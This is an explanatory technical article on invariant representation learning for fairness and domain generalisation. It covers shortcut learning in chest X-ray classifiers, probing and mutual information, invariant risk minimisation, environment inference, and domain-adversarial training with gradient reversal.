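# Invariant representations for fairness and domain generalisation: adversarial training, disentanglement and their trade-offs

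## What is an invariant representation, and who wants one?

An invariant representation is a numerical encoding of data that carries as little information as possible about one chosen variable, such as a person's sex or the hospital that took an X-ray, while keeping what a prediction task needs. Researchers in algorithmic fairness want decisions about loans, jobs or diagnoses that do not depend on sex, race or age. Researchers in domain generalisation want a model that stays accurate in a place that supplied none of its training data. Their methods overlap heavily. *Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning* (Xie, Dai and colleagues, 2017) applies the same method to credit ratings, removing information about gender, and to photographs of faces, removing information about the direction of the light.

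### A chest X-ray classifier

A program that estimates the probability of pneumonia from a chest X-ray illustrates most of the difficulties. Its training images come from men and women at several hospitals. X is the image, Y is the label (pneumonia or no pneumonia), and S is the variable somebody wants to remove, either sex or hospital. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses six real collections much like this, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam, in which the share of women ranges from 40.7% to 50.4%.

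The classifier has two parts. The *encoder* is a deep network that transforms the pixels, layer by layer, into a list of numbers, the *representation* Z. The *classifier head* is usually a single final layer, which multiplies each number in Z by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability. In the main network examined in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023), Z has 1,024 numbers. None of them has a preassigned meaning, such as heart size or sex, so an engineer can't tell what information Z contains just by looking at it.

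*Ordinary training*, which the papers call empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts the encoder and the head together to minimise the average error on the training images. It strengthens any feature of the image that lowers this error, whether that feature is a clouded lung or something unrelated to lungs.

### Shortcuts

A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the label in the training data for the wrong reason, so the link may not hold elsewhere. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) gave an early and unusually clear demonstration. The study used X-rays from three American hospital systems with very different *base rates* (the share of positive labels, which doctors call prevalence). Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai in New York, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health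 (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana University's network. Part of the gap was probably real, since most of the Mount Sinai images came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Part probably came from the labelling, since the software that extracted Mount Sinai's labels counted a report as positive whenever the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

Their measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, often just AUC), which nearly everybody in this literature uses. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

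A "model" that ignored the images and ranked patients by hospital alone reached an AUROC of 0.861 on the pooled test images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. More than nine in ten of the pneumonia cases in those two collections came from Mount Sinai, and about eight in ten of the other images came from the NIH, so ranking by hospital usually places a patient with pneumonia above one without it. A neural network trained on images from both places scored 0.931 on new images from the same two and 0.815 at Indiana, which had supplied no training data. The pooled score of 0.931 overstated how well the network detected pneumonia within either hospital, as it scored only 0.733 within the NIH and 0.805 within Mount Sinai.

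To isolate the cause, Zech and colleagues then drew sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, held the overall pneumonia rate at 5%, and varied only how the cases were split between the two. With an even split, the network scored 0.739 on familiar hospitals and 0.732 at Indiana. With nearly all the cases at Mount Sinai, it scored 0.899 on familiar hospitals and 0.641 at Indiana. The Indiana scores are imprecise because the hospital had only 39 pneumonia cases, but every uneven split they tried widened the gap between the two scores.

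The network could use the hospital as a cue because X-rays contain clues to where they were taken. A classifier the team trained to identify the source was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right. Blanking out the token would probably not have helped much, because the network divided each NIH image into 49 tiles, and on average about 36 of them were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty.

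Later networks have the same problem. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* describes models that lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. *The Case for Local AI Development*, a February 2026 article on screening former miners in southern Africa, still lists shortcut learning among the reasons imported X-ray software does badly on patients unlike those in its training data.

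### Accuracy at a hospital never seen

Each hospital in the example is a *domain*, a source of data with its own distribution. Domains can differ in several ways at once. *Learning Disentangled Representations in the Imaging Domain* (Liu, Sanchez and colleagues, 2022) lists the population, image acquisition (scanners, sites) and annotation. The three hospital systems above differed in all of these.

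*Domain generalisation* means training on several domains in order to do well on one that contributed no training data, like Indiana. A company that sells a diagnostic tool to hospitals it has never worked with faces this problem. *Domain adaptation* is easier because the developers can also train on unlabelled images from the new hospital. In both cases, the hope is that if Z contains no information about the hospital, the head cannot base its predictions on hospital base rates, and the information left in Z should be about the lungs.

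### Predictions that do not depend on sex

Fairness researchers want the same classifier's predictions not to depend on the patient's sex. They define this in several competing ways, such as equal rates of positive predictions or equal error rates. In medicine, they worry mostly about underdiagnosis, where the model classifies an ill patient as healthy and treatment comes late. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested for it in CheXzero, a model trained on X-rays without any diagnostic labels. In a Spanish collection, the rate of missed diagnoses differed between women and men by more than 5 percentage points for 31 of 48 radiographic findings. On a smaller American set, the model's gaps between groups were larger than those of three board-certified radiologists who read the same images.

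The goals of fairness and of generalising across hospitals can conflict in a single deployment. One of the 2024 study's models, trained at Stanford to recognise X-rays with no abnormality, wrongly cleared ill women and ill men at nearly identical rates there. On images from Boston, the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, creating a sex gap of 3.2 points that nobody could have found in the Stanford data.

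It can also be hard to tell whether a model's dependence on sex or age is a shortcut. Glaucoma becomes more common with age, and both alter the optic disc. If removing age from Z worsens a model's glaucoma predictions, the model may have been flagging old-looking eyes, or it may have lost part of the real sign of the disease. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (Sharma, 2026) introduces a test that distinguishes the two. On chest X-rays, removing age and sex from the features of three models lowered the AUROC for an enlarged heart and for fluid around the lungs by 0.013 to 0.026. Sharma then paired each diseased patient with a healthy one of the same sex and nearly the same age, so that age and sex no longer predicted the diagnosis, retrained the heads on these pairs and removed the two variables again. The drop in AUROC shrank to below 0.005, the smallest effect the test can resolve. This suggests that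 the models had mostly been using demographics as a shortcut for these two conditions. The result could differ for a disease like breast cancer, where sex is itself a cause.

### Why deleting the column fails

Withholding S from the model, which a University of Toronto machine-learning course (2019) presents as the naive attempt, fails because other variables correlate with S. Deleting the column for sex from a table of loan applicants, for example, leaves occupation, income history and purchases, which together predict sex fairly well. A flexible enough model reconstructs sex from them whenever doing so lowers the average error.

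An X-ray has no sex column to delete, and no one can list the pixels to blank out. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* shows that networks can recognise a patient's self-reported race in a chest X-ray, and that the obvious explanations do not account for it. Body-mass index alone predicts race with an AUROC of only 0.55, while the image models scored between 0.92 and 0.99 even among patients of similar body-mass index. The radiologists in the 2025 study did barely better than guessing when asked to name race from the same kind of picture, so human experts cannot find the signal and crop it out by hand.

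### Probes and mutual information

To test whether Z contains sex, researchers use a *probe*: they freeze the encoder, train a new classifier to predict S from Z, and measure its AUROC on patients not used in training. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, did this with three general-purpose encoders on X-rays from Stanford and got 0.89, 0.98 and 1.00 for sex. The 0.98 came from DINOv2, which was trained on ordinary photographs rather than X-rays, so an encoder can pick up sex without being trained to.

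People often infer too much from a high probe score. Glocker and colleagues illustrate this with points on a plane that are blue or orange, and crosses or circles. A colour classifier and a shape classifier may both need the same two coordinates, weighted differently. A probe on the colour classifier's features will then recover shape perfectly, although the classifier does not use shape to predict colour. So Z must contain information about sex for the head to use sex, but the presence of that information does not prove that the head uses it.

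A low score may only mean that the probe was too simple. Askari and Golnari erased the directions in one encoder's features that a linear model can use to predict sex. A linear probe's score then fell from 0.998 to 0.683, but a small neural network still scored 0.994.

*Mutual information* measures how much knowing Z reduces uncertainty about S, without reference to any particular probe. If half the patients are women, a patient's sex carries one bit of uncertainty. Z shares that whole bit with S if it determines sex completely, and if it shares zero bits, no probe can predict sex from Z better than chance. Researchers cannot compute mutual information exactly for a large network, so they estimate or bound it, but it explains why they work on Z instead of correcting the final predictions. *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes* proves that the mutual information between Z and S limits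 how far the rate of positive decisions can differ between groups, for any decision rule that takes Z as its input, including heads that nobody has trained yet.

### The 2013 aim

That idea of a reusable, cleaned-up Z comes from *Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013), which gave the field its name. The goal was a representation that would "lose any information that can identify" whether a person belongs to the protected group, "while retaining as much other information as possible". An impartial party, perhaps a regulator, builds the encoder, and vendors receive only Z, on which they may train any classifier they need. In the X-ray example, a health authority would publish the encoder, one company would train a pneumonia classifier on its output and another a classifier for enlarged hearts, and neither could discriminate by sex even if it wanted to.

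Their own method, modest by current standards, assigns each person, with certain probabilities, to a small set of prototypes, which are typical points in the space of the data. Training balances three goals with adjustable weights: members of both groups should land on each prototype equally often on average, the prototypes should allow a good reconstruction of the person's original attributes, and they should predict the label. The method needs to know S for every person in the training data, so if S is sex, someone must have recorded it before the method can remove it.

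In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) call the first half of the 2013 aim effectiveness and the second half harmlessness. Much of the later argument is about whether, and where, both can be achieved. They note that researchers using deep networks usually pursue the aim through adversarial training or disentanglement.

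### Two routes

*Adversarial training* adds a network, the *adversary*, that learns to predict S (say, the hospital) from Z. Each training step updates the adversary to predict S better, and updates the encoder to make the head's pneumonia predictions better and the adversary's predictions worse. A common way to make the encoder work against the adversary is to flip the sign of the adversary's training signal before it reaches the encoder. A weight sets how much hiding S counts relative to predicting pneumonia. When training goes well, the adversary ends up no better than chance, and the developers discard it and keep the encoder and the head. A probe also predicts S from Z, but it is trained after the encoder is frozen, so the encoder can't adapt to it.

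*Disentanglement* keeps the information about S but tries to collect it in one place. An X-ray is the product of many underlying factors, including the patient's anatomy, disease and sex, and the scanner. A *disentangled representation* stores these factors in separate coordinates of Z, so that changing one block of coordinates alters only one aspect of the image. Typically the network must also rebuild the image from Z, as in the variational autoencoder, the standard architecture for disentanglement. This keeps the network from simply discarding information. The developers then give the head the coordinates for anatomy and disease and hold back those for sex or hospital. If the disease coordinates still contain some information about the hospital, the head can use it. However, developers choose what to remove after training, so they can use the same encoder and drop sex for one purpose and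 the hospital for another.

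## Are fairness and domain generalisation the same problem?

Fairness and domain generalisation share nearly all of their mathematics. In both, the goal is an encoder whose output Z predicts Y while some statistical relation stays the same for every value of S, where S is a group in fairness and a domain in domain generalisation. The problems differ in what happens to S after training and in why invariance is wanted, and these differences limit what one field can borrow from the other.

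### Three forms of invariance

*Marginal invariance* means that Z is independent of S, so Z has the same distribution at every hospital. *Class-conditional invariance* means that Z is independent of S given Y, so Z has the same distribution at every hospital among patients with pneumonia, and likewise among patients without it. *Predictive invariance* means that Y is independent of S given Z, so patients with the same Z are equally likely to have pneumonia at every hospital. Predictive invariance allows Z to reveal the hospital completely, because it only requires that the hospital add nothing to a prediction that already uses Z.

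Suppose that Z is a single yes-or-no entry, "clouded lung", and that it is "yes" for 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without it at both hospital A and hospital B. Z is then class-conditionally invariant. Pneumonia affects 30% of patients at A and 1% at B, so Z is not marginally invariant, because 31% of patients at A and 11% at B have a clouded lung. It is not predictively invariant either, because a clouded lung means a 77% chance of pneumonia at A and a 7% chance at B. If the pneumonia rates were equal, this Z would satisfy all three conditions, but when the rates differ, the conditions generally exclude one another.

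Each form corresponds to a fairness criterion when S is a group and to a training method when S is a domain.

| Form of invariance | Condition | When S is a group | When S is a domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Z independent of S | Demographic parity | Domain-adversarial training |
| Class-conditional | Z independent of S given Y | Equalised odds | Class-conditional domain-adversarial training |
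| Predictive | Y independent of S given Z | Calibration by group, or sufficiency | Invariant risk minimisation |

*Demographic parity* means that every group receives positive predictions at the same rate. It follows from marginal invariance, because if Z has the same distribution in every group, so does any prediction a head computes from Z. *Equalised odds* means that every group has the same true positive rate and false positive rate. It follows from class-conditional invariance by the same argument, applied separately to people with Y = 1 and people with Y = 0.

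Both arguments hold for any head, but *calibration by group*, where a given risk score corresponds to the same actual risk in every group, depends on the head. If the head outputs the true probability of Y given Z, predictive invariance makes that probability correct for every group. A cruder head can break calibration even when Z is predictively invariant. For example, a head might output "refer" for patients at 10% risk and for patients at 60% risk. If the women it refers are mostly at 10% and the men mostly at 60%, a referral corresponds to a different average risk for each sex.

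Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020) give a longer version of this table in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* and point out that the early fair-representation methods took their independence penalties from domain adaptation. Switching from one criterion to another can require changing only the adversary's input. Creager (2023) describes an adversarial method in *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* in which an adversary that receives only Z pushes the encoder towards demographic parity, and one that also receives Y pushes it towards equalised odds.

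### Invariant risk minimisation

*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) is the best-known attempt at predictive invariance. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) motivates it with a small example in which a feature X₁ causes Y, and Y causes another feature X₂. X₁ and the noise added to it to produce Y both have variance 10 in one domain and 20 in the other. The noise in X₂ has variance 1 in both domains.

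A regression of Y on X₁ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both domains. A regression on both features gives X₁ and X₂ weights of 1/11 and 10/11 in one domain, and 1/21 and 20/21 in the other. Ordinary training therefore relies almost entirely on X₂, and fails badly in any new domain where something other than Y determines X₂. Marginal invariance would not help, because the variance of X₁ differs between the domains. An encoder whose output must have the same distribution in both could not simply keep X₁, the one feature with a stable relation to Y.

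IRM instead looks for a Z on which a single head is the best possible head for every domain separately. For the usual error measures, this amounts to the expected label given Z being the same in every domain. An exact solution would need an optimal head for each domain at every step of training, so Arjovsky and colleagues use a penalty. Write f for the model's output, Rₛ for the average error in domain s, and w for a number that multiplies the output. Training minimises

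sum over domains s of [ Rₛ(f) + λ × (slope of Rₛ(w·f) in w, at w = 1)² ].

If the slope is zero in every domain, rescaling the output would not reduce the loss in any of them. The weight λ sets how much this condition counts relative to accuracy.

Their main test, Colored MNIST, uses images of handwritten digits, each coloured red or green. The label is whether the digit is below five, with a quarter of the labels flipped at random. Colour matches the label in 80% of images in one training domain, 90% in the other and 10% in the test domain. Ordinary training scored 87.4% on the training domains and 17.1% on the test domain, while IRM scored 70.8% and 66.9%. Because of the flipped labels, a model that ignores colour can score at most 75%.

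The proof that IRM generalises covers only linear models and needs many sufficiently different domains. Creager and colleagues acknowledge that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found no consistent gain over ordinary training on a suite of image benchmarks after tuning every method with equal care.

### Groups come back, domains do not

A fairness method that treats women and men alike in training will be used on the same two groups, so developers can check its error rates on new patients from both before release. A domain generalisation method trained at six hospitals has to work at a seventh, and a Z that looks the same at the first six implies nothing about the seventh without a further assumption. The linear guarantee for IRM assumes about d − r + d/r training domains, where d is the number of input features and r is the rank of Z (roughly, its number of independent directions). With ten features,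 that is 19 domains if Z has rank one and seven if it has rank five. Fairness between two groups requires no such minimum unless the model is used somewhere new, as the Stanford classifier was when its sex gap appeared in Boston.

The purpose of invariance also differs. If a regulator requires a bank to approve loans at equal rates across groups, demographic parity is itself the goal, and lost accuracy is a drawback to weigh against it. In domain generalisation, removing information about the hospital from Z is only a means of raising accuracy at new hospitals, so it has failed if accuracy there doesn't rise.

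For the same reason, choosing among the three forms is an ethical or legal question in fairness, but mostly a factual one in domain generalisation. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, tie each form to a different causal structure and show that one hospital's records can contain all three. Symptoms arise from the disease, which calls for class-conditional invariance. Biomarkers can share a genetic cause with the diagnosis, which calls for predictive invariance. Vital signs respond to both the disease and its unrecorded severity, which calls for marginal invariance. Enforcing the wrong form discards useful signal. Their method penalises violations of all three and, during training, shifts the weight towards whichever form Z can satisfy while still predicting Y. It reached the best accuracy to date on three standard image benchmarks.

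The two fields also differ in whether ordinary training already provides predictive invariance. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt showed in 2019 that ordinary training, at least with convex losses, tends to produce calibration by group without any fairness constraint. Campaigners who object to a calibrated model usually want demographic parity or equalised odds as well. In domain generalisation, predictive invariance is the goal, and ordinary training failed to achieve it on Colored MNIST. This is probably because a model can often infer a person's sex from X and adjust the score, whereas it cannot tell from a coloured digit which domain the digit came from.

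Domain generalisation also usually assumes that the labels are correct, whereas in fairness problems the labels themselves may be biased. If doctors at every hospital underdiagnosed women, a model that reproduces their records equally well across hospitals will underdiagnose women at all of them. Creager and colleagues warn that new algorithms may be unable to undo this kind of unfairness.

### Invariant risk minimisation on toxic comments

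Arjovsky and colleagues end their paper with an imagined conversation in which a student suggests using groups as the domains in IRM. Adragna, Madras and colleagues (2020) tried a similar approach on comments from news sites in *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning*. About 28% of the comments concerning Black people were labelled "toxic", compared with 11% of all comments, so a classifier could learn to treat any mention of Black people as a sign of toxicity.

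They built three sets of comments. In each set, half the comments were toxic and half mentioned a given identity. Whether a comment mentioned the identity matched whether it was toxic in 80% of comments in one training set, 90% in the other and 10% in the test set. S is therefore the set a comment came from, and the identity is a shortcut whose strength varies with S. The model was a logistic regression on sentence embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text's meaning.

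For comments about Black people, IRM raised test accuracy from 48.2% to 58.1% but lowered accuracy on data like the training sets from 85.3% to 80.6%. The equalised odds gap, which averages the differences in false positive and false negative rates, fell from 49.6 to 29.8 percentage points, and the demographic parity gap fell from 10.3 to 2.4. Gains for comments about Muslims were similar. Accuracy did not improve for comments about mental illness and learning disability, and the demographic parity gap widened slightly for comments about LGBTQ people.

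These figures are probably optimistic, since Adragna and colleagues chose the training settings partly by test-set scores. Even so, IRM scored far below the 80% they estimated for a model that fully ignored the shortcut.

The stable feature IRM learned was most likely comment length, which predicted toxicity equally well in all three sets but does not cause it. Given the *average* of each comment's word vectors, IRM scored 50%, no better than a coin flip, on both training-like and test data. Given the *sum* of the same vectors, it scored 62.3% on the test set. The sum and the average point in the same direction, but the sum tends to be larger for longer comments. The fairness gain could easily vanish on a site with a tight character limit.

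### When nobody recorded the group

IRM needs a domain label for every training example. Fairness researchers often lack the equivalent labels, such as race or sex, because the law may restrict collecting them or because nobody recorded them. Medical images usually come with a hospital or device number, but it may be unclear which of these should define the domains.

Creager and colleagues' method, *environment inference*, constructs domain labels from the mistakes of an ordinary model. They train this reference model and freeze it. They then give each training example a probability of belonging to each of two domains, and adjust these probabilities to maximise the frozen model's violation of predictive invariance, as measured by the IRM penalty. Finally, they train a new model from scratch on the resulting split, with IRM or another method that uses domain labels.

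On Colored MNIST the reference model relies on colour, so the worst split puts the images whose colour matches the label in one domain and the rest in the other. Red then always goes with one label in the first domain and with the opposite label in the second, so the expected label given colour differs between the domains by 1, the largest possible gap. In the domains Arjovsky and colleagues made by hand, the gap was only 0.1, which gives IRM much less to learn from. IRM reached 68.4% on the test set with the inferred domains and 65.5% with the original domain labels, a difference about the size of the variation between runs.

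Creager and colleagues ran a fairness test on American census records from 1994, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They resampled the data so that 94% of the men and 6% of the women were high earners in training, and reversed these percentages in the test set. Ordinary training scored 31.1% on the test set. Environment inference scored 78.8%, compared with 61.3% for a rival method that also uses no group labels and gives more weight to examples the model gets wrong. They tried 20 settings for each method on the test data, so the ranking is more informative than the scores.

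The method's success depends on the reference model having learned the shortcut. When Creager and colleagues flipped fewer than 10% of the digit labels, shape predicted the labels better than colour did, so the reference model learned shape and the method failed because it removed the useful feature. On a benchmark of toxic comments, the method raised accuracy on the worst-served group from 61.6% to 67.0%, close to the 69.8% of a method that was given the groups. But the reference model that their tuning selected gave every comment the same prediction. The inferred domains were therefore the toxic and the non-toxic comments, so this gain is little evidence that the method can find hidden groups.

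Inferred domains also differ from the groups that the law protects. In the census example, the worst split for a model that relies on sex would put high-earning men and low-earning women in the same domain. This split helps remove the shortcut, but an auditor who needs the error rate for women must still know each person's sex.

*Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) extended the idea, using inferred domains to make invariant learning possible even with a single training domain. Creager and colleagues had tried alternating between updating the split and updating the final model, but saw no benefit. *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning* (2023) uses that scheme again, with one network that infers the domains and another that learns from them.

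### Similar people, similar predictions

*Individual fairness* requires that similar individuals receive similar predictions, whereas demographic parity and related criteria compare group averages. Formally, the distance between two predictions must be at most a constant L times the distance between the two inputs. The developers choose a distance that makes irrelevant differences small, so two biographies that differ only in name and pronouns count as nearly identical.

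Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Adaptation meets Individual Fairness. And they get along*, prove a two-way link between individual fairness and adapting to a new population. Suppose a model is trained on one population and used on another, and the expected label for a given input is the same in both. If training penalises different predictions for similar inputs, the error on the new population has an upper bound made of three parts: the error on the old population, the penalty the trained model still incurs, and the penalty the true relation between X and Y would incur. The bound is only useful if similar inputs really do have similar labels, because otherwise the third part is large.

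Their test case was predicting a person's occupation from a biography, where most attorneys are men and most nurses are women. For each occupation, they took the model's accuracy on the sex it classified less accurately, then averaged these figures over occupations. Two individual-fairness methods raised this average from 77.9% to 80.2%. A third, which also used unlabelled data from the new population, gave 77.6%.

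In the other direction, they treat men and women as two domains and use domain adaptation to align them. The proof assumes that X is the sum of relevant attributes, a fixed shift for sex, and noise, all independent of one another. Under a linear encoder, the distributions of Z for men and women then differ only by a shift, so if they match, the encoder must have removed that shift. In practice, aligning male and female biographies made the predicted occupation more stable when names and pronouns changed. SenSeI, a method built for individual fairness, did better, keeping the prediction unchanged for 97.7% of biographies, but it needs a suitable measure of distance between people, while alignment needs only a way to split the data.

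### One objective for both

Li and Zhang (2024), in *FAIRM*, try to achieve both fairness and domain generalisation with a single predictor. They measure generalisation by the largest average squared error in any domain, seen or unseen. For fairness, they use *multi-calibration*, which requires that in every domain, which can be a group, people with a given score have an average label close to that score. Multi-calibration limits only the systematic error in each domain, whereas the generalisation measure also includes the scatter around it, so a predictor can be fair in this sense and still inaccurate.

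FAIRM keeps a representation Z only if, for every permitted head u, the averages of u(Z) × Y and u(Z)² are each the same across all training domains. From the representations it keeps, it picks the one with the most accurate head. A linear model with p features has 2ᵖ feature subsets to check, but Li and Zhang give a method that examines at most p of them.

FAIRM's predictor provably has the smallest possible worst-case error over a broad class of problems, and is provably multi-calibrated in every domain if the permitted heads can express the true relation between Z and Y. Ordinary training has neither property. The proof assumes that any representation that varies across possible domains also varies across the training domains. Developers can't verify this diversity condition, because it concerns domains they have not seen. FAIRM also beat its competitors on synthetic data and handwritten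 digits.

If the permitted heads include one that ignores Z and always outputs 1, the average of u(Z) × Y is the average label, so a representation can pass the filter only if every domain has the same base rate. Mount Sinai and the NIH, with their very different pneumonia rates, would fail this condition. The other transfers rely on similar assumptions. Adragna and colleagues made exactly half of the comments toxic in every set, and the model of men and women in Mukherjee and colleagues implies equal base rates whenever the label depends only on the relevant attributes.

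## How does adversarial training remove a variable?

Almost every adversarial method repeats the same training step many thousands of times, whether the variable to remove, S, is sex or hospital. For example, the task might be to predict pneumonia from X-rays taken at two hospitals, A and B, where S is the hospital.

### One training step

The computer draws a small batch of X-rays. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014), which introduced the standard version of the step, used batches of 128 images. The encoder turns each image into Z. The head uses Z to output a probability of pneumonia, and the adversary uses it to output a probability that the image came from hospital A.

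Each output has a *cross-entropy loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives the correct answer. The loss is 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and 2.30 when it is 0.1. L_Y is the head's loss and L_S is the adversary's.

The computer then works backwards through the networks to find the *gradient* of each loss, meaning how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. The head's weights take a small step that lowers L_Y, and the adversary's weights take a small step that lowers L_S. The encoder feeds both networks, so it gets a gradient from each, and it steps against this combination, in which λ is the weight on hiding S:

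gradient of L_Y − λ × gradient of L_S

Because of the minus sign, the encoder's step lowers the head's loss and raises the adversary's.

Standard software minimises one loss, but adversarial training must lower a loss for some weights and raise it for others. Ganin and Lempitsky solved this by placing a *gradient reversal layer* between the encoder and the adversary. The layer copies Z unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −λ on the backward pass. It has no weights, and it lets a developer minimise L_Y + L_S with any ordinary optimiser. No mathematical function has both this output and this gradient, and Ganin and Lempitsky call the layer a "pseudo-function".

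For example, suppose Z is a single number and the adversary's probability for hospital A is 1/(1 + e^(−2Z)). An image from A with Z = 0.5 gets a probability of 0.73. The gradient of L_S with respect to Z is −0.54, so raising Z would improve the adversary's prediction. With λ = 0.5, the reversal layer turns −0.54 into +0.27. The encoder steps against this gradient and lowers Z towards zero, where the adversary's probability is one half.

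Some developers instead update the adversary and the encoder in turn, freezing one while they update the other. Xie and colleagues note that alternating gives more control over the balance between the two, but they chose gradient reversal because an earlier team had found it easier to optimise.

### What the game optimises

Freeze the encoder for a moment and train the adversary until it cannot improve. Cross-entropy is lowest when the stated probabilities are the true ones, so the best adversary outputs p(S|Z), the actual share of each hospital among images with that Z. Xie and colleagues prove this for any number of hospitals. The best adversary's average loss is then H(S|Z), the *conditional entropy*, which measures the uncertainty about the hospital that remains once Z is known. By the same argument, the best head's loss is H(Y|Z). The encoder therefore minimises

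H(Y|Z) − λ H(S|Z).

The mutual information between Z and S is I(Z;S) = H(S) − H(S|Z). The first term, H(S), depends only on how many images each hospital supplied, which the encoder cannot change. Minimising the expression above is therefore the same as minimising

H(Y|Z) + λ I(Z;S).

Keeping one bit of information about the hospital is therefore worthwhile only if it removes at least λ bits of uncertainty about pneumonia.

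When the two hospitals supply equal numbers of images, I(Z;S) equals the *Jensen-Shannon divergence* between their distributions of Z. This is the average of how far each distribution lies from an equal mixture of the two, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 bit if they do not overlap.

Suppose Z is a single yes-or-no entry that equals 1 for 80% of images from A and 20% of images from B. The best adversary guesses A when Z = 1 and B when Z = 0, and is right 80% of the time. Whatever Z is, the odds are 80 to 20, so the remaining uncertainty is

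−0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.72 bits.

The hospital carried 1 bit of uncertainty to begin with, so I(Z;S) is about 0.28 bits.

If the encoder blurs this entry until it equals 1 for 60% of images from A and 40% from B, the best adversary is still right 60% of the time, but I(Z;S) is only 0.03 bits. A head that outputs Z would then flag 60% of A's patients and 40% of B's, a gap of 20 percentage points, with almost no penalty on the encoder. The penalty shrinks much faster than the gap in predictions, which is one reason a moderate λ can leave sizeable gaps.

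Xie and colleagues distinguish two cases. If S is unrelated to Y, as the direction of the light is to the identity of a face, the encoder can minimise both terms and, in theory, any positive λ gives the same result. If S and Y are related, the encoder can't minimise both terms, and the result depends on λ.

### Domain-adversarial networks

Ganin and Lempitsky built the method for domain adaptation, where hospital A supplies labelled images and hospital B only unlabelled ones. Images from A contribute to both losses, while images from B contribute only to L_S. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, named the result DANN and gave the theory behind it. For any head, the error at B is at most the sum of three quantities (leaving aside terms that shrink as the data grow):

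- the error at A
- a measure of how well a classifier can tell A's representations from B's
- the error that the best single classifier would make on both hospitals together

Training lowers the first two but cannot measure the third, because B's labels are missing. The bound also requires the adversary to be at least as flexible as the head, since otherwise the head could exploit a difference between hospitals that the adversary cannot detect.

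The original experiments used pictures of digits and traffic signs. The table gives the target-domain accuracy, in per cent, of a model trained only on the labelled source, one trained with the adversary, and one trained with the target's labels.

| Labelled source → target | Source only | With adversary | Target labels known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits → the same digits over photographs | 57.5 | 81.5 | 98.9 |
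| Computer-generated numbers → photographed house numbers | 86.7 | 90.5 | 92.4 |
| House numbers → handwritten digits | 59.2 | 71.1 | 99.5 |
| Computer-generated traffic signs → real signs | 74.0 | 88.7 | 99.9 |

The method failed in one direction, as it did not make a model trained on handwritten digits better at reading house numbers. Ganin and Lempitsky suspect that this depends on how varied the training images are. House numbers come in many styles, so a network trained on them already produces similar features for both kinds of image, whereas a network trained only on handwritten digits separates the two sharply.

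The gains were much smaller for text. Ganin and colleagues trained on Amazon reviews of one kind of product (books, DVDs, electronics or kitchen goods) and tested on another, in all twelve combinations. Adding the adversary to a small network improved results in nine of the twelve, but the average gain was only 0.2 percentage points.

Domain generalisation does not use unlabelled target images, so the adversary learns to tell the training hospitals apart while the encoder learns to represent their images alike. One adversary with six outputs can handle six hospitals, whereas a penalty that compares distributions two at a time needs fifteen comparisons. DANN is still a standard baseline, and *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (2026) describes it in full among existing methods for handling changes in the data.

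### Class-conditional adversaries

In the X-ray collections of Zech and colleagues, 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images and 1.2% of the NIH's showed pneumonia. Suppose an ideal encoder produces a Z that encodes only whether the patient has pneumonia, and the training set has equal numbers of images from both hospitals. The best adversary would guess Mount Sinai for every pneumonia case and the NIH for every other case. It would be right 66.5% of the time, and Z would contain 0.16 bits of information about the hospital. DANN would penalise this encoder even though Z contains no information about the hospital beyond what the diagnosis provides.

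A class-conditional adversary removes this penalty by comparing pneumonia cases only with each other and healthy patients only with each other. Its lowest possible loss is H(S|Z,Y), so the encoder's penalty is λ × I(Z;S|Y), where I(Z;S|Y) is the information that Z holds about the hospital beyond what the label provides. This penalty is zero for the ideal encoder above.

A developer can give one adversary the label as an extra input or train a separate adversary for each label. In domain generalisation, this version is known as CDANN. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), the benchmark study by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, credits it to Li, Tian and colleagues (2018). *Discriminative Domain-Invariant Adversarial Network for Deep Domain Generalization* (2021) notes that most adversarial methods in the field still align the marginal distributions, as DANN does.

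The class-conditional adversary needs the label of every image it compares. Training data meets this requirement when all the hospitals supply labels. In domain adaptation, the target images are unlabelled, so developers would first have to guess their labels.

### Edwards and Storkey's fair representations

Edwards and Storkey (2015) brought the method to fairness in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*. They took the idea from DANN and traced adversarial learning back to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who used it in 1991 to make the entries of a representation independent of one another.

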